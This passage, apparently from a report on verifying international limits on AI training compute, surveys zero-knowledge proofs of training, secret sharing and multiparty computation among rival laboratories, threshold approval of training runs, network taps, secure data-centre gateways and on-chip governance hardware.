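Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, or backpropagation, which calculates the corrections and accounts for about two-thirds of the arithmetic in training. zkDL proved backpropagation for a model with 10 million parameters in finite-field arithmetic, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are wrong to write in one place that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with at least a million parameters. Elsewhere they limit the claim to complete language models in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Their proposed test is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a million parameters and corrections that match the GPU's to the last bit. That model would be about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. They say they would have to redesign the protocol if the test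 revealed a fundamental obstacle.

The first version leaves out mixture-of-experts models. These models choose sub-networks for each token while they run, so a specification written in advance can't list which calculations will take place. The prover would have to commit to every choice and prove that the model made it correctly, including how it broke ties. Proving one step would probably take less work than it would for a dense model with the same total number of parameters, because each token uses only a few of the sub-networks.

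Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem, since the model produces its own training data. If the prover committed in advance to the random numbers used to generate each attempt, the checker could confirm that the model produced the attempt. The grading would also need a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a fixed rule can grade, such as writing a computer program that must pass tests. If another AI model does the grading, that model needs its own training record. These extensions matter for a compute limit because a laboratory that could prove only the pre-training could put its extra compute into reinforcement learning.

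For a run spread over several data centres, the parties would also have to combine records from networks that different organisations control. The design assumes a recording device on every link between servers. It doesn't yet cover cases where one site's device is missing or its records conflict with those from other sites.

Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips add and round numbers differently, so each company's chips currently need their own hand-built circuit. An agreement that included China would presumably also require circuits for Chinese chips, and enough information about their arithmetic to build them. Engineers also need a tool that turns ordinary training code into a specification. Errors in that tool would make honest provers fail, which is safer than letting dishonest ones pass. Chance hardware errors could also make honest provers fail, so a failed check would not prove that anyone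 had cheated.

Some of the difficulty might disappear if developers trained with 8-bit integers and exact sums, because the shortcut for checking matrix multiplication would work again. Current Nvidia chips support this arithmetic, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model pre-trained entirely with it. A treaty could require it, though developers would object if it made their models worse.

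The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or mid-2029, but this depends on progress on several of the open problems at once. It also estimates that custom verification chips will take six to ten years. The two periods are not directly comparable, because a proof of concept would come well before a system that two hostile states had tested and agreed to rely on.

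### Results since June 2026

Later work has made proofs of inference look more practical, but not proofs of training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites a vendor's blog post about Attestable, a system said to produce proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100. That is about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, and Attestable's model is more than twice as large. Nobody has peer-reviewed the claim, and the two systems were tested on different hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, is more pessimistic. It rates zero-knowledge proofs of inference as "Requires R&D" and reports that none of the four vendors it examined offers them.

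Faster hardware may speed up proving less than headline figures suggest. The measurements in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* show no single bottleneck that dominates in every system. In VeriLoRA, with a model of 7 billion parameters, opening commitments took 47% of the proving time for texts of 64 tokens and 26% for texts of 2,048 tokens. A chip that made this step instantaneous would therefore shorten proving for the longer texts by only about a quarter. A proof can also fail for lack of memory. The proof of one LoRA step for a model with 13 billion parameters didn't fit on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, but finished on one with 80.

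Theorists are still working on the rounding problem. A technique by Bitan, Goldwasser and colleagues for tolerating small errors might replace sampling individual numbers, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think this could reduce the computation needed for proofs by a factor of 10 to 100. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) also addresses the problem.

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues still considered it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model. Their system instead proves how well the finished model predicts test texts. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor chooses the texts, and the developer produces the proof. For a model with 13 billion parameters and texts of 512 tokens, the parts they tested took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to verify. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length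 of the training run, which makes the method attractive for rules about what models can do but also means it can't show how much compute went into training one.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) return to checking the calculation by repeating random steps instead of proving the arithmetic. After every update, their system records a small fingerprint of the weights, designed to catch a cheater who changes only a few of them. In measurements of a working system, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory, but the model had only 2 billion parameters, about one two-hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

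Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes that a zkVM, or something equally secure, verifies the program that keeps the record. To run faster, their working version replaces the zkVM with a scrambled program on the developer's own machine. This is secure only if the developer can't forge the program's behaviour. That may be enough for making machine-learning papers easier to trust, which is Liu and Sharma's aim, but a government with skilled engineers and full control of the machine would have far more time and reason to unscramble the program than a researcher would.

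## Adding up compute across rivals with secure multiparty computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a laboratory show that its own training run stayed within a limit, but some rules depend on figures from several parties. Governments might cap the combined training compute of a group of laboratories, or two rivals might agree that neither will use over 20% more than the other. No party can prove compliance alone, because each knows only its own figure. Secure multiparty computation lets them check compliance without sharing their figures. It also suits audits in which the verifier wants to hide its test and the prover wants to hide its data.

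These cases are fairly narrow. The legal thresholds and draft caps described earlier mostly apply to single models or runs, for which separate proofs are enough. A joint limit also doesn't show who is responsible when the total exceeds it. Giving each laboratory a quota would solve this, but then separate proofs would be enough. Some figures may not need to be hidden. Baker and colleagues argue that declarations of who owns which AI data centres would be of little direct use to competitors, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Rivals equally willing to share their compute totals could publish them and add them up.

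### Secret sharing with three laboratories

Suppose that laboratories A, B and C used 3, 5 and 2 units of compute. They use the same method as the three colleagues who added up their salaries, and keep only the last two digits of every sum (arithmetic modulo 100). A picks two random numbers, 77 and 85, and sends the first to B and the second to C. It keeps 41 for itself, so that the three numbers add up to 203, whose last two digits, 03, are A's figure. B and C split their figures in the same way.

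| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 41 | 77 | 85 | 3 |
| B's shares | 12 | 60 | 33 | 5 |
| C's shares | 90 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Column sum modulo 100 | 43 | 45 | 22 | 10 |

The laboratories announce their column sums, 43, 45 and 22. These add up to 110, so the total is 10 units.

The number 77 that B received from A doesn't help B guess A's figure, because for every possible figure from 0 to 99, exactly 100 pairs of other shares would fit with 77. Even if B and C compare the shares they received, A's figure could still be any of these numbers, because it also depends on the share that A kept. *Share Secrets for Privacy* (2024), which applies the same method to forecasting, calls this information-theoretic security, meaning that no amount of computing power can extract the figure from a share, because the share contains no information about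 it.

The modulus has to be larger than any possible total. If the three laboratories had used 110 units in total, the calculation would also have given 10. For totals in FLOP, they could use 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

### What the answer gives away

As in the salary example, the total can reveal a laboratory's figure. If only A and B take part and the total is 8, A can subtract its own 3 and learn that B used 5. The protocol should therefore reveal only whether the total exceeds the limit. This takes more work than addition, because the laboratories have to exchange further masked messages to compare the total with the limit without any of them seeing it. For a few numbers, ordinary computers can do this in a fraction of a second.

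Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal information about a rival's compute. Suppose A and B have a joint limit of 10 units. If A used 3, it can infer from the answer "within the limit" that B used at most 7. If A used 9, it can infer from the same answer that B used at most 1.

Even if the limit is fixed in advance, as suggested earlier, a laboratory can narrow down a rival's figure by running the protocol repeatedly with different inputs of its own. Suppose the figures are whole numbers, the limit is 10, and B used 5. A enters 4, learns that the total is within the limit, and concludes that B used at most 6. It then enters 6 and learns that the total is too high, so B used at least 5. When A enters 5 and the total is within the limit, it knows that B used exactly 5. Each laboratory should therefore have to stick to one figure, and the parties should run the protocol once per reporting period.

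Statisticians often protect this kind of result by adding random noise. The British Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot in which a secure enclave adds up figures from two sites, adds noise to each total and hides any result below 5. This works for counts of people because one person changes a count by at most one, which a little noise can hide. But if one of three AI laboratories accounted for most of the total compute, noise large enough to hide its contribution would make the total useless.

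### Participants who cheat

Cryptographers design protocols to resist different kinds of opponent. An honest-but-curious participant follows every step but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. The three-laboratory example is safe only against this kind. If C waits until the others have announced 43 and 45, it can announce 16 instead of 22, which lowers the total from 10 to 4.

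A malicious participant may break the protocol in any way. In one common defence, every secret number has a tag, which is the number multiplied by a key. The laboratories hold the tag and the key only as shares. If C changes its share of the number, it must also change its share of the tag to match, which it can't do without guessing the key. But C can still quit the protocol, possibly after seeing the result and before the others do. A treaty would have to count quitting without explanation as a failed check.

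In 2007, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed a model between these two. Their covert participant is willing to cheat, but not if it is likely to get caught. The protocol therefore only has to catch cheating with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. For instance, one party could prepare ten encrypted copies of the computation and let the other open nine at random before they use the tenth. If the first party rigged one copy, it has a 10% chance of getting away with it, so ε is 0.9.

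If successful cheating is worth *G* to a party and getting caught would cost it *L*, then cheating doesn't pay when

ε*L* > (1 − ε)*G*.

With ε at 0.9, the loss only has to be more than a ninth of the gain.

The covert model seems to fit states well, since a state caught cheating could lose the whole agreement. But this assumes other countries believe the accusation, and two hostile states could each accuse the other. Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi addressed this in 2012 with a version that gives the honest party a certificate of the cheating that any outsider can check. To add up a few totals, the laboratories might as well use a protocol secure against malicious participants, because it would take very little computation. The covert model would be more useful for a long calculation, such as an audit of a whole training record.

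### Binding the inputs

None of these models stops a participant from entering a false number, because a false number splits into perfectly valid shares.

To prevent this, each laboratory has to commit to its figure beforehand, and the figure has to come with outside evidence, such as a zero-knowledge proof about the training record or a signed reading from a meter on the chips. One type of commitment, invented by Torben Pedersen, is particularly convenient for sums. The laboratory publishes

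*C* = *g*<sup>*x*</sup>*h*<sup>*r*</sup>,

where *x* is its figure, *r* is a random number that hides it, and *g* and *h* are public values from a suitable mathematical group. When anyone multiplies the three commitments, the exponents add up:

*C*<sub>1</sub>*C*<sub>2</sub>*C*<sub>3</sub> = *g*<sup>*x*<sub>1</sub>+*x*<sub>2</sub>+*x*<sub>3</sub></sup>*h*<sup>*r*<sub>1</sub>+*r*<sub>2</sub>+*r*<sub>3</sub></sup>.

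The product is a commitment to the total. The laboratories can use secret sharing to add up both the figures and the random numbers, and anyone can then check the two sums against the product. C's false announcement of 16 would fail this check. If the laboratories want to keep the total secret too, they have to do the check inside the protocol.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) uses commitments in a similar way when several organisations train a model together. Each organisation commits to its dataset, and the computers that run the training produce a commitment to the finished model. They then jointly sign all the commitments, which ties the model to the data for later audits.

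### Sugar beet and salaries

The first large practical use of secure multiparty computation was an auction in Denmark in January 2008. About 1,200 farmers wanted to trade the rights to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only sugar processor. Danisco could have learned from their bids how profitable their farms were and exploited this in later negotiations. Each farmer therefore split the bids into shares for three computers, run by Danisco, the growers' association and a research project. In about half an hour, the computers found the price at which supply met demand, and the farmers traded rights to about 25,000 tonnes of beet. The bids stayed secret as long as no two of the three organisations pooled their shares.

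In Boston, a council set up to close the gender pay gap needed payroll data that employers didn't want to disclose. Researchers at Boston University built a website where employers could submit the figures in masked form. In 2016, 69 employers contributed data on about 112,600 employees, and the combined figures showed that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. Nobody could spot a typing error in a masked submission, so the website had to check the entries on the employer's own computer before masking them.

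These cases show that ordinary organisations can use the method, but both avoided the problem of false inputs. A farmer's bid can't be false in the way a report can, because the farmer has to trade at that price. The Boston employers had volunteered, and nobody could have penalised them for their individual figures. A laboratory that has exceeded a compute limit, by contrast, has a strong reason to lie.

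### AI evaluations with secrets on both sides

Researchers have applied multiparty computation to AI. For example, *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) uses it to let language models look up information in private documents. But the best-known pilots in which two organisations kept secrets from each other used secure hardware instead.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined mentioned earlier, which took place in 2024 in a trusted execution environment on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, of which the transfer and the computation took 71 seconds. The organisations used stand-ins for private data, although Harack presents this as a demonstration on private data. The model was GPT-2, and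 the test data were five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that both were public.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators couldn't see the weights of a Gemini model, and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The nonprofit AVERI tested the model with prompts on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content.

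Trask and colleagues regard this as a hardware version of multiparty computation. Yao's two millionaires could send their bank balances to an enclave, which would output who was richer and then delete the data. This gives the same result as Yao's protocol but relies on different assumptions. Secret sharing requires that the participants not pool their shares, while an enclave requires a secure chip and a manufacturer that doesn't collude with the company running the machine. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues concede that Google's role in the attestation meant placing more trust in Google. AVERI accepted this, but a rival state probably wouldn't.

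The pilot's way of handling secret code may be its most useful idea for compute limits, because it could ease the conflict described earlier between a verifier's secret tests and a prover's wish to review them. In the design by Trask and colleagues, each side may hide parts of its program. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two arrays, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A hidden test could still leak information through its result, so a compute audit should return only a yes or no.

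They didn't fully achieve this in practice. Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or restrict it to approved functions.

### Few proposals for compute limits

Nobody seems to have published a complete protocol for enforcing a compute limit with multiparty computation. The cryptography section of Harack and colleagues' survey of verification tools covers encryption, signatures and commitments but not multiparty computation. Shavit mentions methods for training a model securely across several parties and rejects them as too inefficient for the largest runs. That objection doesn't apply to adding up finished totals, which takes only a handful of additions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches how to combine FLOP counts from many chips in one log, but those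 chips are working together on the same task, not for rivals who keep secrets from one another.

One reason for the neglect may be that adding up the figures is much easier than getting trustworthy ones. Once the parties have trustworthy figures, they can combine them with methods that have worked since 2008.

### Joint approval of training runs

Related cryptography could let several parties control whether a training run starts. In a threshold signature scheme, the parties split a signing key so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign anything.

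Points on a straight line can be used to split a secret among three parties so that any two can recover it. Suppose the secret is 7, and the line is *y* = 7 + 4*x*. The parties receive the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two parties can combine their points to find the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one party alone can't tell where the line crosses the axis. Real schemes use whole numbers modulo a large prime. In a threshold signature, the secret is a signing key, which the parties never reassemble. Each uses its share to produce part of a signature, and the parts combine into one that anybody can check.

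*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes modifying AI chips so that they start a job only when all the parties have signed it. It compares this to permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would similarly require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a way to control a model after training, in which the chips would encrypt the weights as they train the model and several parties might have to cooperate to decrypt them for release.

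The choice of who must sign is political. If four of five signatures are enough, no single party can block a run, but any two can. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers similar votes on the rules that chips enforce, and expects major states to insist on a veto. Without one, the other states could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country. Under the four-of-five rule, the United States and China would each need two votes to have a veto. Together they could then approve anything, and the fifth vote would never matter. A veto would also let either country hold back the other's AI industry for reasons unrelated to safety.

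The signatories need to know what they are approving, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that some of those details may be sensitive. The developer could instead give them a cryptographic commitment to the planned run and a zero-knowledge proof that it stays below the compute limit. Their approval would apply only to the plan, so the chips would still have to block any work that departed from it.

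## Tying the record to real machines

A signed plan, a zero-knowledge proof and a joint total all start from records that the prover supplies, which could be misleading. Suppose a laboratory trained a model last year without telling anyone. This year it could publish the hashes from that run one step at a time, as if the training were happening now, while its chips secretly trained a larger model. Rechecking the old calculations would find no errors, because they were genuine. The genesis proof makes this trick harder, because the verifier chooses the data for the first step. But the laboratory could switch to the old record at the second step. Only one step would then be false, and a random sample would probably miss it.

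The laboratory could also train the larger model and publish no record at all. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want a physical anchor that provides independent evidence of the messages the servers exchanged. The record of the old run would not match those messages, and the secret run would produce messages that no record accounted for.

### Four possible witnesses

| Witness | What it records | Whom the verifier has to trust | Cost | Readiness |
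|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by existing chips | Which code a chip is running | The chip's maker, and anyone who can physically reach the chip | Little new hardware | Near-term for commercial use, requires R&D for treaties |
| Purpose-built governance hardware | Each chip's operations and data transfers | The designers and manufacturers | New hardware, with an unknown effect on speed | Requires R&D |
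| Network cards that sign their logs | Messages between servers | The card's maker and the authors of its firmware | Works with existing clusters | Not rated |
| Passive network taps | Messages between servers, or traffic in and out of a data centre | Its own devices, and inspectors who check the cables | Cankaya aims for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally 1% | Not rated; parts are on sale, but nobody has built the whole system |

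The ratings come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, in which Samar Ansari places 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari also rates counting FLOP on the chip and proving training cryptographically as "requires R&D", and joint cryptographic approval of training runs as "speculative". Of the six verification mechanisms, only physical inspection is "currently deployable". Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

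### Attestation by existing chips

Nvidia's H100 already has a trusted execution environment, marketed as confidential computing. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and a secure part of the server's main processor then verifies the chip's attestation. In principle, an attestation could show that a chip ran an approved training program that counted its own operations.

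Cloud companies offer this feature so that customers who share a machine can't read each other's data. Under a compute limit, the suspect is the owner of the machine, who can open the server and attach equipment to it. In a report cited by Ansari, the research organisation RAND warns that the H100's protections don't cover physical attacks on the GPU's operation. In 2025, researchers broke attestation on current server chips. A signed report from such a chip is therefore weak evidence when a government is willing to attack its own hardware.

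Scale is another difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that confidential computing on GPUs doesn't yet support jobs that use several GPUs, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands. This limitation may be out of date, because the claim relies on a 2025 report and Nvidia had already suggested that its next generation would add such support. A more lasting problem is that some of the chips' cryptography is built into the hardware, so if someone breaks one of those methods, the owner has to replace the chip.

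A national regulator could still make good use of attestation, because it can punish anyone it catches tampering.

### Purpose-built governance hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would add a second processor to each AI chip and enclose both in a tamper-proof case. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the second processor. It could count the chip's operations, hash the training data and coordinate with other chips so that they don't count the same work twice. By accounting for all of the chip's compute, it could also support a negative claim, for example that the chip did no training in March. If somebody broke into the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

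The designers are confident that some version of this is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has published a figure for how much the second processor would slow down the AI chip. The designers also think fully automatic checks on each device are unlikely to work, partly because governments would see them as violating their sovereignty.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this design with two others that could meter compute on the chip. One scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which disables part of it once an authorised allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. The other design uses H100s' existing performance counters. It would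 cost the least, but the counters are meant for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. The total of five and a half to eight years is close to the six to ten years that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect for custom verification chips. An agreement that had to start sooner would need a verification method that works with the chips already in data centres.

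### Recording messages between servers

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose two tiers of device to record the messages that servers exchange during training.

The stronger tier is a passive tap, which the verifier owns and attaches to the cables. The tap copies the messages at full speed, puts them into a standard form and hashes them into a Merkle tree. If the training is exactly repeatable, rerunning a step always produces the same messages, so when the verifier challenges a step, the prover can rerun it and show that its messages match the hashes the tap recorded.

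The weaker tier uses a SmartNIC, a network card with its own processor, to do the same hashing inside the prover's server. The card signs its results and attests to the firmware it is running. A prover who could corrupt the firmware or the supply chain could make the card sign false records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would accept SmartNICs from early adopters because the cards work with existing clusters. But they want taps everywhere once an agreement has to hold against well-resourced opponents.

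Both devices miss traffic inside a server, where Nvidia's GPUs communicate through a separate connection called NVLink. How much this gap matters for a compute limit depends on how many chips share such a connection. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, one server with eight H100s would take about four years to reach their draft treaty's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Nvidia also sells racks that connect 72 newer chips through NVLink. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, one rack could reach the cap in a little over five months without any training traffic passing a tap. The gap is harmless under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because the same rack would need more than 40 years to reach it.

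Network equipment cuts messages into packets, and engineers would also need a standard way to match those packets to the numbers in the training calculation before either tier could work as planned. No standard method exists yet, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the central open engineering problem. For the stronger tier, engineers would also have to build a tap from open hardware that can keep up with the fastest links.

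### A system without shared chips

Cankaya assumes that two rival states will never trust the same processor. Each side has its own trusted computing base, meaning the hardware and software that must work as claimed for a guarantee to hold. The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple enough to inspect, such as glass fibres, one-way links and the walls around the machines.

His example follows a customer's question to an AI model:

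1. The question enters a group of servers through a cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The verifier's tap receives a copy of both. An optical splitter can make this copy without any electronics: in its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light crosses over.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without interpreting the contents, and sends out only the hashes. It adds no timestamps, because their last digits could hide a message.
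3. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirms that nothing else left. Its equipment also converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and changes the timing, which destroys any message hidden in either. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes came through unaltered.
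4. The prover keeps the original traffic, or a way of reproducing it, together with a list of what each stretch contained.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them into a guarded, air-gapped room in the data centre, which has no connection to ordinary networks. The challenge travels through a data diode, a link that carries signals in one direction only. The sending end has a laser and no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser.
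6. The prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes, and the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the weights, the software versions and the number of requests that the chips processed together.
7. At least three separate sets of computers check the traffic against the hashes, repeat the calculation and test whether it obeyed the rules. The prover trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
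8. If all the sets agree, a short verdict leaves the room through a channel that both sides can observe.

If the prover can't produce the traffic behind a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the parties investigate, because the cause could be a lie or a technical fault. If the sets of computers produce different results, no verdict is released. A dishonest verifier could cause such mismatches on purpose, and each one would leak one bit of information. Ten bits would have been enough to reveal the location of a Minuteman missile, so the parties have to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

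Repeating AI calculations takes fast chips, which are too complex to secure. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple device give an untrusted GPU the inputs of a calculation but not the prover's claimed answer. The device then compares the GPU's result with that answer. Malicious software on the GPU couldn't fake a match, because it wouldn't have the claimed answer to copy.

The design revives Simmons's 1988 approach, in which each party to a treaty had to trust only the part of the system it had contributed. But the room also derives from the information barrier, which Glaser and colleagues rejected for warheads because it was hard to certify. The verifier's computers would hold the prover's weights and customer data in readable form, and Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits could matter. His main reassurance is that the room could be as small as three server racks, which guards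 can watch far more closely than a whole data centre. He would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.

The system also fails if the prover can communicate with its servers by some route that avoids the taps, such as radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters, enclosures and jamming could keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but that aiming for zero is unrealistic. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 205 years, but a short message, such as the answer to a military question, would still get through.

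### What the taps reveal about training

Cankaya designed the system mainly to check how states use their models, so he puts the taps on the links that carry questions, answers and files. A compute limit applies to training, and most training traffic never crosses those links. To monitor that traffic, the verifier could tap the links between servers, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. The servers exchange corrections at every step, and for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one full set takes up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Cankaya suggests copying only random samples of this traffic.

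The alternative is to treat the whole training cluster as a closed box and tap only its connections to the outside. The operator could then train a secret model inside the box, and the verifier would have to detect it indirectly, by rerunning samples of the declared work to see how much of the chips' time it needed. If much of their time was left over, that would look suspicious.

The verifier could also test whether the machines have room for a secret model. It would fill their memory with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces at very short notice. If the prover had deleted some of the data to make room, it couldn't answer in time. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives hours, so the prover would lose some working time. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that such a test can distinguish data in one server's memory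 from data in its neighbour's, which the prover could fetch within a few millionths of a second.

### The secure gateway

The most detailed hardware design is for a gateway at the edge of the data centre, meant to stop the prover from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

A server can hide data in many parts of ordinary internet traffic. For example, when it opens a connection, it picks a port number from about 28,000 options, and that choice can carry nearly 15 bits. The gateway replaces such numbers with random ones and translates them back when the reply arrives. It also briefly holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries less information. Such a device is called an active warden, and the idea goes back to Simmons's work in the 1980s.

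If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them. Each side therefore commits to its own number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

The gateway then hashes the contents of the packets and sends the hashes to the verifier. A hash alone protects only data that is hard to guess. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. A verifier could therefore hash every possible packet in advance and read the whole conversation. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in a packet or hashing about a hundred packets together.

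Cankaya and colleagues haven't built the gateway. Their only measurement is of a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving customers would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. A much faster gateway looks feasible, because Python is slow and other engineers have built active wardens that run at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They estimate that the prover would need 1,260 petabytes to store a year of traffic. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

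The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. Because of rounding differences, a verifier who reruns a calculation has to tolerate small deviations, and a prover could use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable calculations would prevent most of this leakage, so the repeatable arithmetic that zero-knowledge proofs of training need would help the gateway too.

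### Can rivals share a chip?

Treaty drafters haven't chosen between checks on the chip and checks outside it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include on-chip checks, and the same four also include external ones.

Cankaya wants researchers to give up on chips that rival states can both trust. He points out that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which leaves the layout intact and is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and in his account they succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state.

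Supporters of governance hardware have two replies. The designers of FlexHEGs recommend making the security processor's design open source so that anyone can examine it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect. A government's laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors might find traces of the tampering. Ansari accepts that a backdoor added during design or manufacture would be more serious, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

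For rival states, Cankaya has the better argument. A tamper-proof case stops a chip's owner from altering it, but doesn't stop its maker from building in a flaw. If American laboratories had to use an American company's chips to prove their compliance to China, China would suspect the maker as much as the owner. An open design would reassure China only if China could also confirm that the factory had followed it.

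Even so, Cankaya's system requires each side to have processors that it trusts, and he admits that securing even those is difficult. Taps can't record what happens inside a server, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that trusted execution on the GPUs could fill that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether checks outside the chip can cover every case. They note that, as a last resort, inspectors can have a facility's electricity cut off, which requires no trust in its chips.

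### Who is building these systems

Companies already sell many of the parts. Cankaya mentions that the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 network devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store trading traffic, partly because regulators require such records. Researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into an active warden. Each of these systems has a single owner whom everyone relying on it has to trust, and nobody has demonstrated how to adapt them for two hostile owners.

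The engineering company Amodo Design is working on several of the missing pieces. According to Cankaya, Amodo has compared ways of tapping data-centre networks and is investigating whether optical splitters work on the fastest links under realistic conditions. The answer will largely determine whether taps between training servers are affordable. Amodo has also run a first experiment on wiping memory. Another company, TamperSec, is developing tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips.

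Amodo also provides GPUs fitted with measuring instruments, under the name Side Channel Cloud. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which cites this service, studies a different source of evidence, the electric current that a GPU draws. The recordings it lists come from Nvidia H200 chips and include training hidden inside work that the operator had declared as serving customers, which makes the test more realistic than most. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only in cooperative settings, and that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

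## What is left to inspectors: undeclared machines and unexplained failures

A network tap or current meter can only record activity at a machine that inspectors know about. A laboratory could pass every check in its declared data centres while training the forbidden model in an undeclared warehouse. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed the secure gateway, exclude hidden compute from the scope of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*. Inspectors would have to look for such machines by other means. They would also have to find out why a declared record fails a check, because a faulty chip and a false entry can produce the same mismatch.

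### Counting chips

Inspectors can start looking for undeclared machines in sales records. In an interview with Nautilus, the statistician William Fithian points out that AI chips leave long paper trails when companies make them, sell them and write them off. A business that hid a purchase from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to establish whether exported chips are still where they should be, who is using them, and whether that use is prohibited. The export-control agency, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks, and the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

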